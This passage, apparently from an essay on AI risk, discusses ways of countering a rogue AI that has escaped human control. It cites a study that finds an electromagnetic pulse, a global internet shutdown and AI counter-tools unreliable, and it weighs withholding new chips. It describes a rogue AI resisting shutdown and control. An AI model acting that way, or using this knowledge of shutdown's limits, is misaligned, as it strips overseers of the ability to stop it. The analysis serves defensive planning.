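That leaves the outer rings, where people have the same problem as a dependent AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue system. According to *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025), the study found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic side effects. The pulse and the shutdown would damage systems that people rely on, and using the AI tools would require people to trust another AI.

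New chips are a more promising target, because people could withhold them from a rogue AI without cutting off anyone's food or electricity. The few companies that make advanced chips would have to cooperate, and the AI could keep using its existing chips for years.
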